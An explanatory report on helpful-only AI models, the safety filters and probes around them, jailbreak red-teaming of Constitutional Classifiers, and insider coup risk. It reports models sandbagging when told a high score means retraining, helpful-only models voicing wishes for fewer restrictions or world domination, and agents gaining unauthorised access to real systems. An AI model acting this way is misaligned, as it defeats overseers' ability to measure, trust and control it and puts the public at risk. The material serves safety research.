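# Unrestricted AI models kept behind safety filters: the risks, and where safety should be built in

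## Models, filters and the versions a company keeps

An unrestricted AI model is a version of a language model that carries out requests the public version refuses. AI companies often keep such versions to find out how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands. Some customers also want them. A life sciences company, for example, may have legitimate questions about viruses that a public chatbot refuses to answer. The public version usually has the same abilities, but the company restricts access to them partly through the model's training and partly through filters, access rules and monitoring around the model. Researchers and companies disagree about how far to rely on each, and several incidents in 2025 and 2026 have made the disagreement a practical one.

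Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sells its best public model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos. The two are the same underlying model, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's 9 November announcement of the newest pair. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations with beneficial work to do in those fields can apply for Mythos.

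### What the weights hold

Any such product runs on a very large file of numbers, called the weights. Software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights in billions of small calculations to predict the text that should come next. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has eight billion weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it anywhere, whether or not the company agrees.

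Training sets these numbers. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, both released in September, included public internet pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. (A system card is the report a company publishes on a new model's abilities and safeguards.) Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal of chemistry and programming but has no settled habit of answering questions, let alone declining them.

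Post-training shapes how the base model behaves. Instruction training uses example answers and graded attempts to turn it into an assistant that does what people ask. Safety training, which Anthropic calls harmlessness training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests and to behave well in general. Both adjust the same weights, so every copy of the trained model has the same tendency to refuse. If a company leaves out all or most of the safety training, it gets a helpful-only model, which is mainly useful for measuring what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

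Safety training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place, so people can still reach it with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get a model, or the filters around it, to allow what they should block. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that many highly effective and widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current AI models when no filter protects them. Anthropic has some interest in saying this because it sells a filtered product, but the statement covers its own kind of safety training as well as its competitors'. Refusals alone therefore look like a weak defence against a persistent attacker.

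### One request on its way through

So companies add a wrapper, meaning every safeguard outside the weights. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 meeting in San Francisco, where more than forty-five researchers, engineers and policy people described safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. According to the report, most closed models, which companies serve over the internet without releasing the weights, come with some safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Developers who build on open models more often have to assemble their own.

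Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Fable 5.1 to write an attack on the software that runs a city's water supply. Anthropic's first chance to stop this comes before the model receives the request. Account checks and access rules determine which version of the model the user reaches and which filters apply, and an ordinary account gets all the filters.

The model then receives the request together with a system prompt, a text that the company places before the conversation. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The company can also change those instructions during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives the example of a user who seems to want spam or malware. Once a filter has flagged the conversation, the system can add instructions to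 steer the answer. But a system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it.

Filters don't depend on the model's cooperation in that way. A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one filter checks the prompt and another checks the response. For cybersecurity, Anthropic uses a different, two-stage design in Fable 5.1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to hacking. A trained classifier then examines only that portion and determines whether to block it, taking the probe's result into account. This design should block the water-supply request.

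A harmful request that gets past the input filter still has to get past the model's safety training, and Fable may refuse it. If Fable begins to comply, a filter that also watches the output can cut the answer off. In most of Anthropic's applications, when a filter blocks a user, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead of the user getting an error message. This fallback model has its own safety training and can also refuse.

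Some safeguards work only after the event. A company can run slower, stronger classifiers over stored conversations to look for jailbreaks that got through. Anthropic listed this among its measures in its safeguards report of May 2025, but by February 2026 it had given the practice a lower priority for chemical and biological misuse because it hadn't found the results actionable enough. It put more emphasis on a bounty scheme and on patching the jailbreaks found through it. The scheme pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic worries most about these because it expects a biological weapons project to take an amateur months and dozens of questions, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use. It concedes that it can't be confident of this, because an attacker might get a full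 plan out of a single session.

All this checking slows responses. Khatri and colleagues cite delays of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various filter models, and the delays add up because the response filter has to wait for the model to finish. Their own probe, which they trained on the internal activity of LLaMA-3.1-8B, ran alongside the model in under a millisecond. It scored 99% on one set of test prompts and 83% and 84% on two others, using a measure (F1) that combines the share of flagged items that are truly harmful with the share of harmful items that the probe flags. Those scores are impressive for such a small probe, but it missed nearly one in five harmful items on the two harder sets, and the set with the 99% score included only plainly worded requests, not disguised ones. The experiment shows that a model's internal activity can be used to detect harm. The researchers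 leave to future work the question of whether this still works against a determined jailbreaker.

The other drawback is false positives, harmless requests that a filter blocks. A company can at least adjust its filters after release to reduce them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, while continuing to block virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm. Because filters are so easy to adjust, they can also become weaker from one month to the next without any change to the model itself.

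### The versions of one model

During training, a company saves copies of the model's weights at various points, called snapshots, and tests several of them. The snapshot it plans to ship is the release candidate. Snapshots can also have different wrappers, so one model can exist in at least six versions.

| Version | Safeguards in the weights | Safeguards in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None from safety training | Internal access rules and protection against theft |
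| Helpful-only snapshot | Little or no safety training, though the model may still refuse now and then | Access for staff and chosen testers only; filters only if the company adds them |
| Safety-trained release candidate | Full safety training | Internal access rules and monitoring; the public filters may or may not be attached |
| Public product with filters (Fable 5.1) | Full safety training | Filters, system prompt, fallback model, monitoring and account rules |
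| Trusted-access product with fewer filters (Mythos 5.1) | Full safety training; the weights are identical to the public product's | Vetting of users; looser filters in the fields for which a user has approval |
| Evaluation set-up with filters off | Depends on the snapshot under test | Filters off on purpose; isolation of the test computers and monitoring remain, if the testers set them up properly |

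A company may also keep models that the public can't use in any version. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

A model variant can be "unrestricted" because its weights differ from the ordinary product's, as with a helpful-only model, or because it has the same weights but its filters are off. Anthropic used both kinds to test Mythos 5.1. The experts who probed its knowledge of biological and chemical weapons generally worked with a helpful-only snapshot, since refusals would have lowered the scores. The cybersecurity tests ran on Mythos 5.1 itself, with its safety training intact and its filters off.

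The usual vocabulary hides the difference. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only version "does not include any safeguards", and in the next paragraph that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards". Taken literally, the second statement can't be right, because Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Mythos lacks some of the filters. Even that needs qualifying for the version customers get, which Anthropic describes in its summary as having "more permissive safeguards". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the newer pair in the same terms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

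A bit of notation from Khatri and colleagues makes the point more exactly. They treat a jailbreak as a search for a prompt *p* that solves

maximise H(M(*p*)) subject to G(*p*, M(*p*)) = 0

Here M(*p*) is the model's answer to the prompt, H is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and G is 0 when the filters flag neither the prompt nor the answer. If the filters are off, the condition on the right disappears, but the attacker still has to find a prompt that the model won't refuse. A plain request will usually get a harmful answer from a model without safety training, but the attacker still has to get both the request and the answer past the filters. Both obstacles are gone only when a helpful-only model runs with its filters off.

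The two also differ in how easily a company can undo them. It can turn filters back on for any copy of the model that it runs itself. Adding refusals to a helpful-only model takes more training, though the company can put filters in front of the model in the meantime.

### Four routes to harm

If someone steals the weights, they can run the model on other computers without the company's filters, account checks or monitoring, and only the safeguards trained into the weights remain. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so it doesn't matter which one the thief was after. In February 2026 Anthropic believed that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but it expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

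People with legitimate access may misuse an unrestricted variant, and many people have such access. At the time of that report, Anthropic allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological and chemical filters, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. It was also willing to serve models without those filters to any suitably authorised user on secret and top-secret US government networks. Anthropic vets exempt organisations, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions in large organisations only to named individuals who need them, rather than to everyone at once. Access keys can still be stolen, so Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for them, particularly those of exempt organisations.

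A filter may miss a harmful request, because of a jailbreak or an ordinary error, or it may not be running. Even a filter that scores perfectly in tests gives no protection on a platform where it hasn't been connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological filters were absent from platforms used by its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026.

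The model itself may also take harmful actions without a malicious user. This has become a serious possibility now that models work as agents, running programs and using the internet on their own. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the internet connection was deliberate, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blames both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is a fault in the weights rather than in the safeguards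 around them. By the end of August Anthropic was building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

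## Helpful-only research models: their uses and their behaviour

Companies make helpful-only models mainly because refusals can hide what a model is able to do, and an attacker with a good jailbreak wouldn't face those refusals. They treat a helpful-only model's results as an estimate of the most the model could do for someone with bad intentions. A company that worries about its own staff running models with weaker safeguards could stop making such models.

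### Tests, training data and experiments

Anthropic describes the practice in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5. It gave an earlier helpful-only snapshot to expert red teamers, who played the attacker to find out what the model would contribute. It used the same snapshot for automated tests on known biological weapons and for "uplift trials", which compare what people achieve with and without the model. In the chemical trial, seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group, though a control group of three is small. Tests of AI research ability and most tests of designing new biological sequences rarely provoke refusals, so Anthropic can run those on the finished model.

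When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own, the finished model refused. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of the ability it would have needed. Without that version, Anthropic would not have learned that Opus 5 does such work badly.

The number of helpful-only snapshots tested varies by model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several, along with several safety-trained snapshots and the release candidate. It then checked 1,000 test transcripts for signs that the model had held back. These came from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and one helpful-only snapshot, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. For the human-run tests of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions only one helpful-only version of each, from earlier in training, so the measured ceiling is that of a closely related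 version rather than the released model. Anthropic calls both versions representative, but it never directly compared the Mythos 5 version with the final model.

Helpful-only models also help to build safeguards. Ko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Helpful-Only Large Language Models*, trace this use back to Constitutional AI, a 2022 training method in which a helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers against a list of principles and rewrote them. The classifiers used in filters learn to recognise dangerous answers from examples, which a model that refuses harmful requests won't write. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, suggest using helpful-only models to write these examples.

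Helpful-only models are also used in experiments on alignment, which aims to give models the goals their makers intend. In some of its behaviour audits, Anthropic uses a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the investigator, which has to invent situations that might lead another model to misbehave. A model that kept refusing to write such scenarios would be a poor investigator. Researchers may also need a helpful-only model to train other models with different values, since a safety-trained model might resist doing so.

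### Versions for outside researchers

The companies mostly keep these models to themselves, and two groups have tried to give outsiders a substitute. Zhao and Dong made Jinx, a family of ten helpful-only models, from open-weight models by DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. They argue that outside researchers can't properly check how safety training fails without an unrestricted version of the model to compare against. If the safety-trained model gives much the same harmful answer as the unrestricted version, something has gone wrong with the safety training.

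On 100 harmful prompts, the ordinary Qwen3-32B refused 89% of the time and its Jinx version never refused. The Jinx version also scored lower on a set of maths problems, 80% against 87% for the original, and for the smaller Qwen3-8B the score fell from 75% to 63%. Zhao and Dong call the loss of ability minor, which may be true for studying refusals, but twelve points is a lot if the purpose is to find the most a model can do.

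The Jinx paper also describes Jinx as a "laboratory toy", on the grounds that the open-weight models of the time weren't capable enough to pose significant risks. But Jinx's developers planned to keep updating the series as more advanced open-weight models came out, and each update weakens that defence.

Ko and colleagues considered a different user, a developer who wants to train a model under its own safety policy and uses another AI to grade the answers. A grader that has already learned someone else's policy tends to apply that one instead. In their example, the developer's policy allows information about dangerous substances if it is easy to find on the web, but a conventional model still marks such an answer as harmful.

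To measure the problem, Ko and colleagues collected 196 pairs of answers in which the more helpful answer was also the harmful one, and asked models to choose the more helpful. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 19%, which means it chose the safe answer too often for confusion about the question to be the only explanation. A model trained with the researchers' own RAIL framework scored 70%.

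RAIL works mainly by removing refusals from ordinary instruction data before training. In one public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, RAIL's classifier marked 832,858 of about 1.96 million turns as refusals. A developer who leaves out safety training may therefore still end up with a model that refuses, because it can learn to refuse from the ordinary data. Even after the cleaning, RAIL's model refused 15% of the test prompts, compared with 53% for a model trained on the same data uncleaned.

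The method doesn't distinguish refusals on safety grounds from honest "I don't know" answers, so it removes both. Losing the latter is a drawback in a research tool. On a set of factual questions, the RAIL model attempted 98% and the ordinary one 80%. Ko and colleagues point out that the share of attempts that were correct held steady at just under 5%. But because the RAIL model attempted more questions, wrong answers rose from about 76% of all the questions to about 93%.

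### How the training spreads

Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves on harmless requests. The best-known such effect is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broadly bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes the typical case, in which a model trained on bad advice about one topic behaves maliciously on unrelated ones. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers about car repair might recommend fraud to someone who wants to earn money quickly.

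OpenAI measures the effect by asking the model open-ended questions and having a second model judge what percentage of the answers are misaligned. Models became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any one of many fields, but not after training on correct answers. Inside the affected models, OpenAI found patterns of activity that correspond to misaligned characters. These patterns grew stronger after training on bad advice and helped cause the bad behaviour. It is roughly as if the model had learned what sort of assistant gives such advice and then behaved like that assistant in every context.

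Helpful-only training may not have the same effect, because a helpful-only model gives users what they asked for, whereas a model that gives bad advice betrays them. When Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025, they found that it disappeared if the user in the training examples had requested the insecure code. On that evidence, helpful-only training might look fairly safe.

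OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, used for the company's internal evaluations, recommended suicide to users without any prompting. The researchers thought this was probably a side effect of the helpful-only training, and further training on harmless human-written data made it worse. In a separate experiment, OpenAI rewarded o3-mini for giving wrong information or writing vulnerable code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version.

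*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, two schemes that train AI safety researchers, was more systematic. It covered five existing models: Jinx 32B, Anthropic's own helpful-only versions of three Claude models, and a Qwen model whose released weights someone had modified to remove refusals. The researchers used Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions and StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. They also tested for flattery, obedience to system prompts and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can).

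| Helpful-only model | Broad misalignment | Refusals of harmful requests | Other faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | Frequent, often extreme | Almost none | Regrets harmful answers when questioned; agrees with delusions |
| Stripped Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Some | Almost none | Agrees with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasional | Almost none | Agrees with delusions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not singled out | Frequent | Regrets harmful answers when questioned |
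| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not singled out | Some | Agrees with delusions; sandbags more than the safety-trained version |

Jinx sometimes suggested crimes unprompted. It also expressed a wish for world domination, and occasionally referred to a nonexistent system instruction to "ignore human laws and values". This behaviour makes Jinx less useful for one of the purposes Zhao and Dong proposed, which was to show how a model authentically behaves without constraints. Jinx has problems of its own, which affect any comparison between it and a safety-trained model.

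Sonnet 4's misalignment was milder and easier to understand. The model tended to express a wish for fewer restrictions and filters so that it could help people more. The researchers see this as a natural extension of learning not to refuse, but think it could be very dangerous in a highly capable model.

Oddly, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 would answer a harmful request and then, when the user asked about it, express regret and call the answer inappropriate. They had learned the behaviour of a helpful-only assistant but not its character. Most of the models also failed a simple test of steerability. They could follow other system prompts, but when one told them to refuse harmful requests, they complied with the requests anyway, so a company can't use such an instruction to make these models safe, even temporarily.

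### Looking for the cause, and two remedies

Nobody outside the companies knows how most of these models were made, so the researchers made their own. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, mixed with maths problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally increased as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models kept refusing harmful prompts and showed no egregious misalignment. The faults therefore seem to come from the compliance data rather than from retraining itself.

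Starting from a base model didn't avoid the problem. Some open-source base models still often refused harmful requests after learning to follow instructions from harmless maths examples alone. Training on harmful compliance also often caused more misalignment in base models than in a model that already had safety training. These results make it harder to think of a helpful-only model as simply a model with the safety left out.

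Both remedies are meant to teach the model a character for which answering everything makes sense. The researchers wrote a constitution, a document that describes how a good helpful-only assistant behaves, and added questions and answers about it to the training data. For some models they also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many invented documents based on the constitution.

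The constitutional models showed less emergent misalignment and expressed less regret than models trained on harmful compliance alone. They were better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and still complied with nearly all harmful requests when it didn't. The models trained on documents had the steadiest characters and hardly ever expressed regret. The researchers also tested for hidden misalignment by asking about power right after a series of harmful requests. Misalignment rose slightly in the document-trained models but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

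The models flattered users only slightly less, and still often agreed with deluded users despite training meant to prevent it. They did worse on several measures when they had to answer without reasoning first. Some described themselves as ordinary safety-trained assistants when asked directly.

The documents also had a side effect. In one experiment, researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems and information that a high score would lead to retraining. The document-trained models sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, significantly more than the others. Some did so without being given a goal to protect, because they had invented one, such as getting deployed. The documents improved the model's character more than any other remedy, but they made its test results less reliable, and testing is the main reason for making the model.

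### What leftover refusals do to a danger test

A capability test on a helpful-only model is reliable only if the model is trying to do well. If it isn't, the company underestimates what an attacker could get from the model and may protect it too lightly.

Even slight holding back can matter when a model's score is near a threshold. A model capable of scoring 0.80 on a test would score 0.76 if it lost a twentieth of its marks through refusals or half-hearted work. On two long virology tasks where Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91. Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme rewards, not to a real loss of ability. The lower score made little difference in this case because Anthropic already treats its recent models as possibly able to help with known weapons, but a similar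 shortfall could matter more in another evaluation.

To check whether models were holding back in tests, Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only Mythos 5. A researcher then read the nine that looked most suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but then did the work. In two, it wrote in its reasoning that it wouldn't try too hard at the most sensitive part of the task. These eight cases make up less than half a percent of the model's 1,700 transcripts. The ninth contained a harmless reservation about gaming a benchmark.

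Anthropic concludes that the hesitation probably had little effect on its results. It says the hesitation didn't make the work clearly worse, and that an expert working with the model would notice it and get round it. It also says that several of its most important tests involve nothing harmful, so they give the model no reason to hesitate. That last argument is persuasive for those tests, but the other two depend on noticing the hesitation, and the check relied heavily on what the model wrote down. In another transcript, the helpful-only model justified its help partly by noting that it appeared to be in an evaluation, which leaves some doubt about how it would behave if it thought the request was real.

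Anthropic again saw occasional refusals and underperformance in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Its red teamers also found that the model made overoptimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 itself, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version and is looking for remedies. Poor calibration and weak new ideas are also among its reasons for deciding that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. If helpful-only training makes a model a worse scientist, some of that reassurance comes from testing the helpful-only version and wouldn't apply to a jailbroken copy of the product.

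In about 1,450 simulated investigations, the helpful-only Mythos 5 took harmful actions on its own initiative at the same very low rate as the finished model. The biggest change was that it acted less consistently with its views. It would recognise that an AI shouldn't help with misuse and then help anyway. This was a light version of the audit, without realistic computer environments for the model to act in, but it suggests that emergent misalignment as bad as Jinx's isn't inevitable.

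### The argument about insiders

A model that helps despite its stated objections is convenient for a tester, but also for anyone else in the company with access to it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Its argument starts from the fact that a coup takes many people. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to go along.

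Advanced AI could do the work of those people. Davidson and colleagues mean systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, so the present risk depends on how close models are to that level. In biology and chemistry, at least, none of Anthropic's expert testers had rated a model as equal to a world-leading expert by the time of Mythos 5.1.

Only a few organisations, led by a small number of people, build the strongest models. A chief executive or a government official could demand exclusive use of the newest system on grounds of security or productivity, and the rest of the world might not know what that system could do.

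The system would also have to obey. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, and about secret loyalties that someone trains into a model and that later models inherit. A helpful-only model would obey without any tampering, because the company has already trained it to comply with whoever is using it.

Finally, the misuse has to go unnoticed for long enough. A company that uses AIs in place of human staff may have no one who would talk to the press or the police. A company far ahead of its overseers could also hide things they have no means of detecting. This step depends most on the company's own arrangements. Misuse is much harder to hide if the company logs every use of its helpful-only models and several people read the logs than if the models sit on a server open to all senior staff.

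Any estimate of how likely this is depends on judgement. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, mentions an estimate of 10% over the next thirty years. Today's helpful-only models would be awkward for an insider to use, because they express regret and tend to agree with deluded people. Character training partly corrects this, so work that improves these models for research could also make them more useful to an insider.

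Anthropic's decision in 2026 to limit Claude Mythos to selected users revived the debate. *The coup that arrived early* goes too far in presenting the restricted release as Forethought's warning come true. Exclusive access is one of the risk factors in Forethought's report, but Mythos has safety training and went to outside partners for defensive work. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls the restriction sensible because it gave people time to improve defences, and predicts that competitors and eventually open models will catch up. If so, exclusive access won't last, but more people will have abilities that could do serious harm.

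### Limiting access, and what it would cost

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several outside parties. They want governments to oversee the projects more closely and to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, so they value measures that no one person can switch off.

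In a comment under the summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a reader asked why companies should train helpful-only models at all. If a model resisted misuse at every stage of its training, there would be no unguarded version for an insider to take. Someone replied that the idea was plausible and suggested that companies could retrain a model to be helpful-only for each evaluation that needs it, then delete the weights.

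Deleting the weights would shorten the time in which anyone could misuse them. It would do less to stop an insider who can run training, since Zhao and Dong removed the refusals from open models with what they call a relatively simple recipe. It would also make odd results harder to check, because the model that produced them would be gone. A company that has to make a new model for every test will also be tempted to rush and use the kind of training that produced misaligned and regretful models in the 2026 study.

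Giving up helpful-only models altogether would hinder safety research. Anthropic would have to rely on jailbreaks or guesswork to estimate how much its models could help someone make a known biological weapon, and it would lose the helpful-only model it uses as an investigator in some audits. Outside researchers would lose the models they use for comparison and grading. But fewer tests need helpful-only models than the number of snapshots suggests, because many already run on the finished model without trouble. A company could keep its helpful-only versions for the tests that provoke refusals, and give access only to named people, for a fixed period and with monitoring left on.

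## Constitutional Classifiers: how an external filter works and how well it holds

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are the best-documented filters built using helpful-only models. Anthropic published a first version in February 2025 and a much cheaper one in January 2026. The test results show fairly well what a filter adds to a model's own refusals and how much work it takes to get past one.

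### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts by writing a constitution, here a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the filter should allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list includes permitted topics because a filter whose only training examples of chemistry involve weapons may learn to block chemistry in general.

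*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a helpful-only model then writes questions on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals, which would otherwise be labeled as harmful answers in the training data. Automated steps translate and paraphrase the rest, and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also generates new attacks, and contractors supply harmless questions to reduce false positives. If Anthropic learns of a new danger, it can edit the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

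Anthropic trains an input filter and an output filter on this material. The output filter reads the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and after each token it estimates

p(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

The filter estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful (*y* = 1), given its first *k* tokens, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold. Users expect to see text as it is generated, and the system can't take back what they have read, so the filter has to stop harmful answers early. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, it stopped 117 only after the model had given away something harmful.

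### What the first red teamers found

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. A language model marked each answer against a checklist, and the answer counted if it contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as a helpful-only model's answer. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate is 4,720), and nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions.

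However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past, so the result is weak evidence about how well a filter that users would tolerate would hold.

Participants did get partial answers, and the most successful one got full detail on six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that such partial help wouldn't be enough for a long project. Suppose building a weapon takes 50 steps, and an amateur completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the filter lets through full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing all 50 falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million.

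But this model allows only one try at each step. If the amateur could recognise a failure and make up to three independent tries at each, the chance of finishing would be about 54% even with the filter. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and acknowledge that real people can recover from mistakes, so the two-in-a-million figure shouldn't carry much weight.

They also compared the filters with safety training, using a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts. A helpful-only model without filters gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input filter cut this to 2%, and adding both filters cut it to 0.5%. These results somewhat understate the value of safety training, because the red teamers had reworded many of their questions to look innocent, which often left the model with little reason to refuse.

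A second test avoided most of that problem by using only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Of these jailbreak prompts, which were about chemical weapons, 86% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its safety training, and 4.4% worked when filters were added. For these prompts, at least, nearly all the protection came from the filters.

The second test used a more practical version of the filters, with a smaller model and a longer list of permitted topics. They added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable in questions about chemistry.

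Anthropic then gave the public a week in February 2025 to try to get a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Almost 14,000 people tried. The 339 who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

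Anthropic fairly points out that an automatic grader gave participants feedback that a real attacker wouldn't have, and that the company would normally have patched the filters during the week but left them unchanged. The challenge was still a more realistic test than the prototype's, and participants got past the filters in less than a week.

### Reading the question with the answer

Each of the two filters judged only its own part of the conversation, so an attacker could get past both by making sure neither part looked harmful by itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that led to it.

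Attacks that get past filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get incorrect chemistry answers. But the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two filters it replaced. To save money, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it, an arrangement known as a cascade. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Only the larger one can block. The first stage can be set to flag traffic readily, since its false alarms use some extra computing but don't inconvenience the user. With newer models and better engineering, the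 cascade cost less than a fifth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

### Probes

Most of the remaining cost came from the first stage, which Anthropic then replaced with a linear probe. A linear probe takes the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

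p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers set in training, and σ is a function that converts any total into a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a mid-sized open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier.

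The labels used to train a probe apply to whole conversations, but a conversation that ends with nerve gas may begin with a harmless question about school chemistry. Naive training would teach the probe to flag that question too. The researchers gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that a harmless opening hardly counted. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time to keep one odd word from stopping an answer.

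In the finished system the probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The decision on those conversations depends on a weighted sum of the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. It uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original two filters. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

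"External filter" is a slightly misleading name for the probe, because the probe needs the model's internal activity. This means only someone who runs the model can use one. A business that builds a product on Claude over the internet can add its own text filter but not a probe. The probe is still part of the wrapper, since the company can modify or disconnect it without changing the model's weights.

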